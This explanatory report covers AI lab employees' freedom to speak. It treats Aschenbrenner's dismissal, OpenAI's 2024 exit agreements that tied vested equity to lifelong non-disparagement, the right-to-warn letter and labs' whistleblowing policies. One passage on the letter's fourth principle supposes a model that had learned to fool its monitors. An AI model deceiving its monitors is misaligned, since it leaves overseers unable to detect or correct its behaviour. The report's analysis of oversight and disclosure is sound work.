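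The memo itself would help explain the warning. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, US federal and California law prevent OpenAI from barring people from working there because of their nationality. HR would have had a reason to step in if Aschenbrenner had urged the company to distrust its Chinese staff. But if he had asked only for better protection of the weights, the remark he attributes to HR would be very hard to defend.

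OpenAI's treatment of other employees would also be evidence, especially its treatment of anyone who shared a similar draft with outsiders but had never written to the board. Izmailov might be a useful comparison. If he shared something equally mild and had no previous warning, his firing would show that OpenAI was willing to fire people for that alone, and the memo would not be needed to explain Aschenbrenner's dismissal. If he shared something much more damaging, his case would not help OpenAI in this way.

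For now, Aschenbrenner's account has the advantage of being detailed, and some of the details reflect badly on him, such as his forgetting who had the document. His account is also plausible even if nobody plotted against him. Employers commonly punish a second offence more harshly than a first, and a manager who saw a warning on his file could simply have followed that practice. But if the first "offence" was telling directors that the company's secrets were poorly protected, routine discipline would still have punished him for informing the board.

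### A dispute about what to protect

In the memo, Aschenbrenner wanted OpenAI to spend more on guarding weights and algorithms from foreign spies, so this was not a simple conflict between a safety researcher who wanted openness and a company that wanted secrecy. He says he kept the future cluster out of the document he shared. He complained that managers called security their first priority but neglected it whenever it competed for serious resources. OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, told the Times that the company had begun investing in security years before ChatGPT.

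Aschenbrenner and OpenAI disagreed about which information needed protecting. He thought he could safely discuss AGI timelines and preparedness with outside researchers as long as he left out technical secrets. OpenAI, if he describes its objection correctly, also considered a sentence about its planning confidential. That sentence would be far less useful to a spy than the model weights, but more useful to three outside safety experts, who might have told OpenAI whether its preparations were adequate.

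## How did OpenAI's exit agreements keep former employees silent?

Aschenbrenner could turn down OpenAI's exit agreement without losing any vested equity, because he had none. OpenAI told colleagues who had stayed longer that they could lose their vested equity unless they signed. The agreement barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from revealing that the agreement existed.

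Piper (2024) revealed the agreement to the public on May 17, 2024, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. Five days later, Vox published key documents from hundreds of leaked pages.

### What a departing employee had to sign

At the time, OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units, which promised a capped share of any future profits. New employees had little warning about the conditions. Their paperwork said they would have to sign a "general release" when they left, a term that ordinarily means only a release of claims.

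The conditions were in the incorporation documents of the holding company that handled the units. A former employee who did not sign the release within 60 days would lose all her vested units. OpenAI could also reduce the vested units of anyone it dismissed to zero, "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company", and it had the same discretion over who could sell units in a tender offer. Another clause let it buy back a former employee's units at any time for their "fair market value". Staff had declared to the tax authorities that the units were worth $0 when they received them, so some asked whether the company could take the units back for nothing. OpenAI said it had never done so.

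Departing employees received the release with a letter that repeated the 60-day rule. Besides a promise not to sue, the release contained a ban on recruiting former colleagues, a ban on interfering with OpenAI's business relationships, and a non-disparagement agreement with no end date. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 forum post, quotes the wording, which barred employees from making "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to anyone in a way reasonably calculated to harm its reputation. A true statement can still be disparaging, so accuracy was no obvious defence. Anyone who broke the agreement was liable for all the damages OpenAI might suffer, without limit, so a former employee whose blog post lost the company a large contract could in principle owe more than she would ever earn.

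It is less clear how far the ban on interference went. According to the forum post, it covered anything that might make OpenAI less valuable, which could include helping to write a regulation. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed one of these agreements, thought it was meant only to stop people from taking the company's business relationships. His reading fits the clause better, since the clause lists employees, suppliers, investors and the like. But a researcher reading it alone, with her savings at stake, could not be sure that OpenAI's lawyers would agree with him.

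The release also required her to keep its terms secret "now and forever". Former employees who had signed could not explain why they never criticised OpenAI, so outsiders could easily take their silence to mean that they had no complaints. They also could not warn current staff about the terms, so those staff had no reason to consult a lawyer or negotiate while their jobs still gave them leverage.

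The incorporation documents gave departing employees 60 days to sign, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the offer expired after seven. When one employee asked for another week to get legal advice, a company representative replied that OpenAI needed the signature within seven days. Another, who asked for two more weeks, was told that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

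Most people gave in, but one former employee declined to sign the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then changed its threat from saying it might cancel his units to saying that without a signature he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". He would still own the units but might never be able to turn them into money.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He understood from the paperwork and his exchanges with the company that he would lose his vested equity after 60 days if he refused to sign the exit agreement. He talked it over with his wife and refused anyway, and OpenAI accepted his decision.

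TIME puts the value of the equity Kokotajlo gave up at approximately $2 million. Replying to a forum post by simeon_c, Kokotajlo said it was unclear how to value the equity, but that it was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. He confirmed to another user that this meant the family had $15 left for every $85 he gave up. If both figures are right, the family kept about $350,000. Neither figure can be exact, because the equity units had no market price.

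In the same exchange he said he wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company, but wasn't sure what he would say and was a bit scared of media attention. He was prepared to give up most of his family's wealth for the freedom to voice opinions and discuss public facts. He would still have had no right to reveal what he had seen at work, because he remained bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined.

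Some accounts call Kokotajlo the first employee to refuse, but that is hard to establish because the agreement was secret. Aschenbrenner says he refused the same spring. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* lists three more former employees, Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger, who either did not sign or never received the offer. Kokotajlo's refusal mattered more because he talked about it. The secrecy term bound only people who had signed, so he could tell a journalist that he had given up his equity to avoid signing.

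### A threat that OpenAI never carried out

OpenAI says it has never cancelled anyone's vested equity. This is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it sounds, because the company would have had little reason to cancel any if nearly everyone signed the exit agreement.

Suppose the engineer who found the missing test resigns from a lab with terms like these. She has $2 million in vested equity and another $350,000 in savings, which is roughly Kokotajlo's position. She suspects the company is bluffing and puts the chance that it would really cancel her equity at 10%. Refusing to sign then costs her, in expectation,

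0.10 × $2,000,000 = $200,000.

She should sign unless the freedom to criticise the lab is worth more than $200,000 to her, and very little of the value of that freedom would go to her. If her criticism leads the lab to test its models properly, everyone who might have been harmed benefits, but she alone carries the risk.

The $200,000 also understates the pressure, because losing almost everything is worse than ten times as bad as losing a tenth of it. Economists often model this by assuming that people care about the logarithm of their wealth, so that each halving hurts equally. On that assumption, the engineer's gamble is as good to her as a certain amount C, where

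ln C = 0.9 × ln($2,350,000) + 0.1 × ln($350,000).

This gives C of about $1.94 million. She would pay just over $400,000, twice the expected loss, to avoid a 10% risk. A richer colleague with the same equity and doubts would pay less, so the threat probably affected people without other money most strongly.

A ban on selling can be just as effective. The engineer might think the company very unlikely to cancel her shares, since that would invite a lawsuit and terrible publicity, but easily believe that it would leave her off a list of approved sellers. If she puts the chance of that at 50%, and values shares she cannot sell for several years at 40% less, she would keep every share but still have an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.4 × $2,000,000, or $400,000.

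These probabilities are invented, but former OpenAI staff did have trouble selling their shares. By June 2024 the company had held three tender rounds, the first in mid-2021, and former employees typically sold months after current ones, as CNBC (2024) reported from an internal document. In at least two rounds, former employees could sell at most $2 million each, compared with $10 million for current employees, according to a second report by CNBC (2024). At that limit, someone who left with $6 million in shares would have needed three rounds to sell them all, as many as OpenAI had held by then.

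Beth Barnes, who went on to lead research at METR, signed the release when she left OpenAI. In the discussion under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, she wrote that she was fairly sure fear of a financial penalty had not affected her decisions, and that it had never occurred to her that the company could take back her equity or stop her from selling it. She had also assumed that the non-disparagement clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. But she thought signing had probably had some effect on her, because she wanted labs to see her as someone who keeps to what she signs and can be trusted with confidential information. Such clauses may therefore work best on conscientious people, and evaluators who depend on a lab's goodwill have more reason than most to keep to what they sign.

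### The apology and the signatures

After the first article appeared on May 17, an OpenAI spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. People close to the company told her that this was a change of policy as they understood it. When she asked whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

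The next day, Altman confirmed on X that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity and said it should never have been there. He called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed running openai", and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." He said the team had already spent about a month fixing the paperwork and that any worried former employee could contact him. In a message to staff that leaked to Vox, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the provision dated from 2019 and the team had caught it about a month earlier. He took the blame for its not being caught sooner.

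The documents that Vox published on May 22 made these apologies harder to accept. In a letter he signed, Kwon had told a departing employee that she must sign a release within 60 days to keep her units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. The three signatures on the last page of the incorporation documents, dated April 10, 2023, were all Altman's. When Vox asked how the clauses could have been included without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly, and Kwon apologised again for the distress it had caused.

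Altman's signature makes him responsible for the clauses but does not prove that he had read them. Chief executives sign long documents that lawyers have prepared, and the equity terms were a small part of these. Kwon's position is more awkward, since the demand in his letter was one plain sentence. Altman's statement also leaves open whether he knew that departing staff routinely promised never to criticise OpenAI. If he did, he might have wondered why they agreed, since the company gave them nothing new in return, but he may never have thought about it. The messages between executives and the lawyers who drafted the clauses would probably settle the matter, but OpenAI has not released them.

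On May 23, OpenAI told former employees in a memo, described by NBC Los Angeles, that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also dropped the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. A spokesperson said OpenAI would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure paperwork and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". The spokesperson added that the company was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now".

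The memo did not mention OpenAI's power to decide who could sell shares. A spokesperson had told Vox that former employees had always been eligible to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work", but a person can get the same price and still be allowed to sell less or have to wait longer. Fortune (2024) reported that earlier share sales had penalised former employees who joined competitors. In June, after more press coverage, OpenAI said that current and former employees could take part equally in its annual tender offers. This removed the most believable remaining threat, but it was a change in company policy and, as far as anyone outside knows, not a right that former employees could enforce.

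Kokotajlo got his equity back. In the meantime, he and other current and former lab employees had signed an open letter asking AI companies for a right to warn the public about risks.

### Who was free to speak afterwards

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees. Some people suspected that it had left out those whose criticism would matter most. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements. At the time of writing, only five had said publicly that OpenAI had released them. The list of former employees included people who now ran safety evaluations or advised governments on AI.

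The post borrowed an idea from phone and internet companies, which sometimes publish a notice that they have never received a secret government demand for data. If the notice disappears, readers can guess that the company has received one. Former OpenAI staff who were free to criticise the company could likewise say so, and readers could begin to suspect that those who stayed silent were not free to.

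This silence was hard to interpret. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, wanted to acknowledge the release email he received, but noticed that although he could now criticise the company, he still could not mention the agreement that had stopped him from doing so. He asked human resources for permission and got it. Others may not have asked. Hilton suggested more ordinary reasons for staying silent, such as wanting to avoid controversy or having nothing bad to say about a former employer. The figure of 500 was also an upper limit, since several people on the list replied that they had never signed anything.

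Piper's contacts are better evidence. She wrote in the comments that about half a dozen former employees she had known before the release later told her they had been freed, and that many others had since confirmed the same. Except for people with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who signed after 2019 and did not receive the email. People who signed before 2019 did not always receive one, but OpenAI released them if they asked. She might still not have heard from someone OpenAI had deliberately left bound, since contacting her would have been risky. But selective release would have been hard to keep secret, and the company was already under close scrutiny.

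The exception for mutual agreements, in which the company also promises not to disparage the employee, probably covered few people, but important ones. Piper said Ilya Sutskever had such an agreement, and thought the OpenAI executives who left to found Anthropic probably did too. If so, the memo did not release some of the people who had known the company's leaders best.

OpenAI also worded the emails differently, telling some former employees that it was "releasing" them and others that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. The second promise is weaker because intentions can change. Barnes pointed out that the original agreement required both parties to sign any change, so she could not tell what legal force an email had. In practice, OpenAI would have had trouble breaking its promise. A judge might well hold it to a written promise that hundreds of people had relied on, and suing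 a former employee for reasonable criticism would have revived the scandal.

None of this affected the confidentiality agreement that employees sign when they join. Barnes thought that agreement was a bigger obstacle to criticism than the non-disparagement clause, because so much of what insiders might criticise is what they saw at work.

### Would a court have enforced the agreements?

Barnes later took legal advice and came to believe the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. There are fairly good reasons to think so, but OpenAI dropped the terms before any court ruled on them.

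A contract normally requires each side to give the other something, which lawyers call consideration. A company can buy an employee's silence with severance pay because she wasn't already entitled to it. But vested equity already belongs to her, so a promise not to take it away gives her nothing. By this reasoning, offering Aschenbrenner unvested equity had a much stronger legal basis than offering to let Kokotajlo keep his vested equity.

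Employees had accepted their equity under documents that required a general release on departure, so OpenAI could have replied that it was only holding them to the original bargain. The strength of that reply depends on what "general release" meant. If it had its usual meaning, an employee owed OpenAI only a promise not to sue, and the company could not add a lifelong ban on criticism to the same document. If the equity documents defined the term more broadly, or let the company choose the form, OpenAI's case would have been stronger. The company could also have strengthened its position by adding a small new benefit, such as a promise not to disparage the employee in return.

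One commentator suggested that departing employees sign a plain waiver of claims drafted by a lawyer and submit it before the deadline. This would have met the condition as written without giving up any freedom to speak. Nobody knows whether it would have worked, and an employee with $2 million at stake might not have wanted to be the first to try.

Employment law also cast doubt on the agreements. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces US law on workers' right to organise, ruled against severance agreements with broad non-disparagement and secrecy terms. But the ruling concerns employees' rights to discuss and improve their working conditions, so it might not protect a manager, or a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous. A 2024 complaint to the US securities regulator challenged OpenAI's agreements on other grounds.

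These doubts would have been of limited help to someone with seven days to decide. She would first have had to find a lawyer who could explain an unusual kind of equity, and even a good case can take years and cost a great deal. OpenAI's control over share sales did not depend on the non-disparagement clause, so the company could have lost in court on the clause and still left her out of the next tender offer.

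### Ordinary clauses and Anthropic's version of them

Non-disparagement clauses are common well beyond AI. Shen (2024), in *Healing the workplace means letting ex-employees tell their side of the story*, argues against them but says they have been standard in separation agreements for years. Employers have some reasonable motives for using them. A manager who dismisses someone often cannot publicly explain why without exposing the company to a lawsuit or revealing private facts about other staff. The company can therefore do little to answer a former employee's one-sided account, so it pays for silence in advance. It keeps the terms secret so that the next person to leave does not demand the same amount. An employee who dislikes the deal can turn down the few weeks' or months' extra pay and speak freely.

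Anthropic's agreements were closer to this pattern. In the summer of 2024, after users of an AI safety forum pressed the company, a co-founder acknowledged that it had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity. Companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, so the terms probably applied to a smaller share of departing employees than OpenAI's did, but Anthropic gave no numbers.

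The best account of an actual agreement comes from Neel Nanda, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months. He received cash for signing and had no equity that the company could threaten to take away. The clause bound both sides and made exceptions for protected disclosures under British law and for reporting crimes or regulatory breaches. Anthropic also paid for an independent lawyer, who explained the agreement to him and negotiated some changes. OpenAI, by contrast, refused someone a second week to find a lawyer.

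But Nanda also had to keep the "terms and existence" of the agreement confidential. Until 2024, people who heard him praise Anthropic could not know that he had promised not to criticize it. OpenAI's agreement had the same secrecy requirement, which was its worst feature after the threat to equity. The co-founder said that some past agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Nanda replied that his had been quite explicit. Anthropic then said it was not claiming that it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement, but it did not explicitly say that it had.

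Anthropic said it had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since June 1, 2024, shortly after OpenAI's reversal. It let everyone who had signed say so, and promised not to enforce the agreements against people who raised safety concerns. It was unclear whether they could criticise the company on other subjects, and Anthropic said it would keep honouring mutual agreements. But when Nanda asked, it released him completely. He then said that he was broadly a fan of Anthropic but worried about its willingness to push AI capabilities forward and make the race between labs worse. He also wrote that when he took the money, he had undervalued his ability to speak freely and had not seriously considered walking away.

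### Exit terms since 2024

Much less is public about what the labs ask departing staff to sign now. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they dropped non-disparagement clauses from their standard paperwork, but there has been no leak on the scale of 2024's to check those statements against. The exit agreements of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have received far less attention.

In August 2025, current and former OpenAI employees were planning to sell a combined $6 billion or so in shares, according to *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025). Including former employees is consistent with OpenAI's promise of equal access, but the total cannot show whether the company turned away any particular critic.

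OpenAI has also shortened the wait before new hires' equity begins to vest. It cut the wait from twelve months to six in April 2025 and abolished it that December, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025), which adds that xAI had made a similar change in the summer. This could make dissent easier or harder. Under the old rule, a new employee who became alarmed in her tenth month had a strong reason to say nothing until her first year was up. Now she can leave at any time and keep what she has earned. But the company could then use that equity to keep her quiet, since she will one day want to sell it, whereas someone who left before the first vesting date had none.

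Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his equity would vest. He warned in a post on X that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", although he still owned equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic asked him to sign anything when he left. Because he had no vested Anthropic equity, the kind of threat OpenAI once used would not have affected him, so his speaking out is weak evidence of what a colleague with several million dollars in the company would feel able to say.

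Two months earlier, Fortune (2026) had interviewed a former OpenAI researcher named Ho, who had just started his own company and was trying not to think about his locked-up OpenAI equity. He said it was a "huge proportion" of his net worth and that he was "stressing about what's going to happen to it". Anyone with that much money in shares they can sell only with OpenAI's consent has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if their exit agreement has no clause about criticism.

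## What did the right-to-warn letter ask for, and have the labs granted it?

On June 4, 2024, eighteen days after Vox revealed OpenAI's exit terms, thirteen current and former lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to make four commitments, one of which would have ruled out exit agreements like OpenAI's. The others mostly concerned the confidentiality agreements that staff sign when they join, which are a bigger obstacle to speaking out.

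Seven people signed the letter by name. Five had left OpenAI: Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright, Daniel Ziegler and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign his exit agreement. Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, the only named signatory still at a frontier lab, worked at Google DeepMind. He had previously worked at Anthropic, and his secret non-disparagement agreement with that company was apparently still in force when he signed.

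The other six, four current and two former OpenAI employees, signed anonymously. Eleven of the thirteen signatories had worked at OpenAI and none listed Meta or xAI as an employer, so the letter is better evidence about OpenAI than about the industry. No current OpenAI employee signed by name. Some signatories said they feared retaliation, which would explain this, although employees might also have wanted to avoid the press. Three prominent AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

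### The argument for a right to warn

The signatories began with the risks of AI, from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control that could end in human extinction. They pointed out that governments, other experts and the AI companies themselves had acknowledged these risks, but did not try to prove that they were likely. A company cannot easily dismiss an employee's worry as absurd when it has publicly called its own products dangerous.

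They then argued that companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and that special forms of corporate governance are not enough to change this. They gave no example, but many readers would have thought of OpenAI's board, which had tried and failed to remove Sam Altman the previous November.

The companies also know a great deal that outsiders do not, such as what their systems can do and how well their protective measures work. In 2024 they had only weak duties to share some of this with governments, and no duty to share it with anyone else. The signatories doubted that all the companies would share it voluntarily. They concluded that as long as governments lacked effective oversight, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account.

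But broad confidentiality agreements stopped those employees from raising their concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. Ordinary whistleblower protections did not help much, because they focus on illegal activity and many AI risks are not yet regulated. Bullock and Arnold later quoted this last point in their article on protecting AI whistleblowers.

The argument requires only that employees know things outsiders don't, not that they be wiser than their managers. Its premise that companies have weak duties to share information is the most dated, since California and the EU have both passed laws on frontier AI. The signatories allowed for this change by arguing for reliance on employees only while government oversight is ineffective. Their case still holds because regulators learn most of what they know about internal models from the companies.

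### What the signatories asked for

Under the first principle, a company would not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risk-related concerns, or punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". The word "enforce" extends the promise to agreements people have already signed, and "hindering" seems broad enough to cover leaving a former employee out of a share sale. But this principle would not stop the company from forbidding criticism of its pay or management style, or from dismissing a critic who still worked there.

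The second principle asks for a "verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former staff could take concerns to the board, to regulators, and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. An employee should be able to check for herself that nobody can identify her. The letter does not specify how, but an outside body could, for example, receive the report and pass on only its content. The independent organisation might be the most useful of the three for the engineer who found the missing safety test, because it could look at the records and say whether the old score was a fair substitute. A friend or an anonymous adviser could not do that without a breach of her contract.

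The third principle asks companies to support a culture of open criticism. Staff could raise risk-related concerns with the public as well as with the board, regulators or independent experts, "so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests are appropriately protected". They would not have to try a private channel first. The engineer could write an article arguing that her lab's safety framework is too weak. It is less clear whether she could mention the skipped test. The gap in the records is hardly a trade secret, but it is confidential under her contract, and the letter covers confidential information separately.

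### Going public with confidential information

Under the fourth principle, the most radical, a company would promise not to retaliate against current or former employees who "publicly share risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed". The signatories conceded that people who report concerns should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that once a company has an adequate anonymous process for reaching all three recipients, staff should use it first. Until then, staff "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public".

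If a lab builds a good channel for raising concerns, its staff commit to trying it before they speak to a newspaper. This gives labs an incentive to build one.

How the principle would work in practice depends on what "failed" means. Suppose the engineer's lab has the full process and she reports the missing test. If the lab then runs the test, she has no reason to go public. If nobody replies for six months, the process has plainly failed. It is harder to say whether the process has failed if a reviewer listens carefully and explains that the old score is good enough because the two models are nearly identical, but she still disagrees.

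The letter sets no deadline and doesn't say who decides whether the process for raising concerns has failed. If the process fails whenever an employee rejects the answer, she has the final say over what the company keeps secret. But if it fails only when nobody considers the concern, a lab could satisfy the principle by holding a meeting and changing nothing. The independent organisation would be the natural choice to decide, since it would have expertise and no stake in the launch, but the signatories did not give it that role.

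The letter is also unclear about trade secrets. Its principle on open criticism protects them, but its fourth principle, on confidential information, rules out only unnecessary disclosure. If a model had learned to fool its monitors, and nobody could understand the danger without a description of the training method that caused it, the fourth principle, read literally, would protect an employee who published the method after other channels had failed. A narrower reading, in which trade secrets stay off limits throughout, is more plausible because the signatories had just said that those secrets deserve protection. Even so, a company's lawyers would notice that the letter sets a looser condition for the riskier kind of disclosure.

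### Objections and replies

Employees can misjudge a risk. In its own policy OpenAI calls the evaluation of safety concerns a "high context endeavor", best done in ordinary discussion among colleagues who know the background. The danger also grows with the number of people who know something. Suppose the skipped test really was harmless, 20 employees know about it, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that the public must hear of it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them goes public is

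1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The signatories' answer is the independent organisation. If its experts could persuade nine out of ten mistaken employees that their worry was unfounded, each employee's chance of going public would fall to 0.5%, and the chance that anyone did so to about 10%. These invented figures illustrate how much depends on the experts and on whether employees accept their verdict. The letter does not oblige anyone to accept it.

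A disclosure is also irreversible. A lab can apologise to an employee it punished unfairly, but it cannot make a competitor forget a training method. AI companies have used this argument outside their own walls too: according to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections on the ground that they could expose trade secrets. (Anthropic did publicly endorse California's SB 53, which includes such protections, in September 2025.)

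Part of the reply is that most warnings need no secrets. "The lab launched this model without testing whether it can break into networks" would not help a rival build anything, although it might encourage a few customers to try. The other part is that silence can be irreversible as well. Let B be the harm that a justified warning would prevent, and C the cost of a false alarm. Going public is then worthwhile if the chance that the employee is right exceeds

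C / (B + C).

If B is nine times C, the threshold is 10%. This supports the signatories, because it can be right to warn people about a large danger that probably isn't real. But it also shows why labs are nervous, since an employee who thinks extinction is at stake will set B so high that almost any suspicion meets the threshold. A rule for public disclosure therefore needs some check other than the employee's estimate of the stakes.

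Another worry is that colleagues would stop speaking freely. A colleague told the engineer why the test was missing, but he might have said nothing if he had expected to read his explanation in a newspaper. Managers might also leave known critics out of the meetings where they could do the most good. The letter has no rule about colleagues' private remarks, which is a gap. The signatories could reply that staff already hold back under the current rules, and that colleagues would have little to fear from a critic if the company had properly dealt with her concerns. No one seems to have measured which effect is larger. The damage would probably depend on how often people went public, and a promise that employees used once in five years might change very little.

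Finally, internal channels might be enough. The signatories partly agree, since they would have staff use a good internal channel first. *Call on AI Companies*, a post supporting a campaign to make labs publish their whistleblowing policies, adds that three-quarters of award recipients in the US securities regulator's whistleblower programme had first tried to raise the matter internally. That suggests few whistleblowers go straight to outsiders, but it cannot show how often internal channels work, because people whose employers fixed the problem had no reason to contact the regulator.

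Supporters also argue that internal reporting is dangerous. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) cites research that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. This is weaker evidence than it looks because it doesn't account for how many people report internally. If 95% of the people who speak up do so internally, a 90% share of the retaliation would make the internal route less than half as risky as the alternatives. The better argument is that internal reporting involves conflicts of interest. A company's lawyers have a duty to the company, and the person who decides whether a concern has merit may report to the person who caused it.

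### Which labs have published their rules

Outsiders can check a company's promises to its staff only if the company publishes them. OpenAI published its promises in October 2024, before any other frontier lab. In July 2025, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which runs the Third Opinion service, launched its campaign for companies to publish these promises. AIWI (2025) said that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had published nothing comparable by then.

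AIWI argues that these policies contain no trade secrets and that companies in other industries publish theirs, which is hard to dispute. A policy mostly explains who may report what, and to whom. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works to reduce large risks from technology, asked xAI why its policy was private, the company answered that it "only applies to xAI employees", which doesn't explain why nobody else may read it. The Information reported that one lab, which it did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

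By January 2026 Anthropic had published a policy too. It covers only suspected breaches of the company's safety framework, so it would cover the engineer's missing test but not a fraud. AIWI notes that Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it has not released. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July with evidence up to June 3, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were still the only two of nine companies with a public whistleblowing policy. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the index relies on codes of conduct and the companies' own survey answers. xAI did not answer the 2026 survey, so its scores are based on its replies from the previous year.

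### Freedom to criticise

OpenAI has largely granted the letter's first principle. It told the Future of Life Institute that its agreements contain no non-disparagement clauses, except where the company and an employee have agreed not to disparage each other. But equal access to share sales still seems to depend on company policy.

In the July 8 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement duties that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. It also promises that any non-disparagement clause it does offer will not stop the person from revealing that the clause exists. The signatories had not asked for this second commitment, even though the earlier agreements had been secret. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic's board can change it.

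Google has not published the terms of its agreements. The index gives it 9 out of 10 for stating that such agreements cannot block safety reports, a score based largely on Google's own account. xAI gets zero because there was no information.

Meta also gets zero, and there is evidence that it enforces such agreements. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left. Meta used it to obtain an emergency arbitration ruling that forbids her to promote her memoir or disparage the company, with a $50,000 fine for each breach. Her case is not mainly about the dangers of AI, so Meta might have been able to bring it even if it had accepted the letter's first principle. But AI researchers at Meta who have signed similar terms can see from it that the company is willing to use them.

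### Anonymous reports and the people who read them

All five labs say that staff can report anonymously. OpenAI opened its hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024, two months before the letter. It takes written and spoken reports and lets investigators ask the person reporting questions without learning who they are. Anthropic uses an outside company's hotline system, NAVEX, and since February 2026 has also let staff ask informally whether something might breach its framework. In a Future of Life Institute survey published in November 2025, Google DeepMind reported technical measures to protect anonymity, while xAI said its policy did not specify any.

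None of this is clearly "verifiable" in the letter's sense. OpenAI says it has no access to data that would identify an anonymous reporter, which may well be true, but employees can't check. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) also prohibited staff from trying to identify anonymous reporters. The main text of the 2026 version omits this ban and commits OpenAI only to respecting a reporter's request for anonymity. The ban may still appear in another document, but it was a useful rule, and its absence is odd in a policy four times as long.

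Monitoring elsewhere in a company can undermine an anonymous hotline. Anthropic plans an "eyes on everything" system that would log all critical AI development and use AI to look for problems, including concerning behaviour by human insiders. There are good security reasons for this, but if an employee anonymously reports a gap in the launch records, and the company can check who opened those records last week, the hotline's own protections won't do much to hide the employee's identity.

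The labs differ more over access to the board. Anthropic updates its board every quarter on reports of possible breaches, substantiated or not. Staff can choose between recipients, and if the complaint is about the officer in charge of the framework, at least one recipient will be a board member. At OpenAI, the people handling a report decide whether to pass serious matters to a board committee. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that staff can also report to a board member, but the example recipients in its published policy do not include one. Google gets full marks in the index for having a separate channel for complaints about executives. Meta is developing a procedure for AI risks that would send reports to its internal governance function, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. Some of these recipients might have approved the decision being reported. xAI listed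 managers, lawyers, human resources and public authorities as recipients, but not the board.

Every lab told the Future of Life Institute that the people who handle reports can investigate senior managers without permission and hire outside experts. Under OpenAI's published procedure, however, compliance, employee relations or a security team may lead a misconduct inquiry, and the investigator then takes the findings to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome". An employee who has broken an access rule to check her facts might hesitate to report through a channel that could lead to the security team.

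*Transformer*'s "Can AI embrace whistleblowing?" criticised OpenAI's earlier arrangement because reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. The 2026 revision put the compliance team in charge instead. AIWI welcomed this but could not tell how independent that team is of lawyers and executives, and found no right of appeal for someone who disagrees with the result.

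Labs have done least about the part of the second principle that calls for anonymous reporting to an independent organisation. An outside hotline operator passes reports back to the company and has no expertise in AI. None of the five labs has publicly described an anonymous route to a body that could judge whether a safety concern is sound.

### Disclosure outside the company

Labs generally accept that employees may go to the authorities, and the law often gives them little choice. They are less willing to let employees go to the public. OpenAI justifies its ban on revealing trade secrets by saying that its technology is important to US national security. The ban is compatible with the letter's third principle, which also protects trade secrets. But OpenAI's confidentiality rules cover much more than trade secrets, and its policy treats unauthorised disclosure to the media as misconduct,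 with no exception for warnings about risk.

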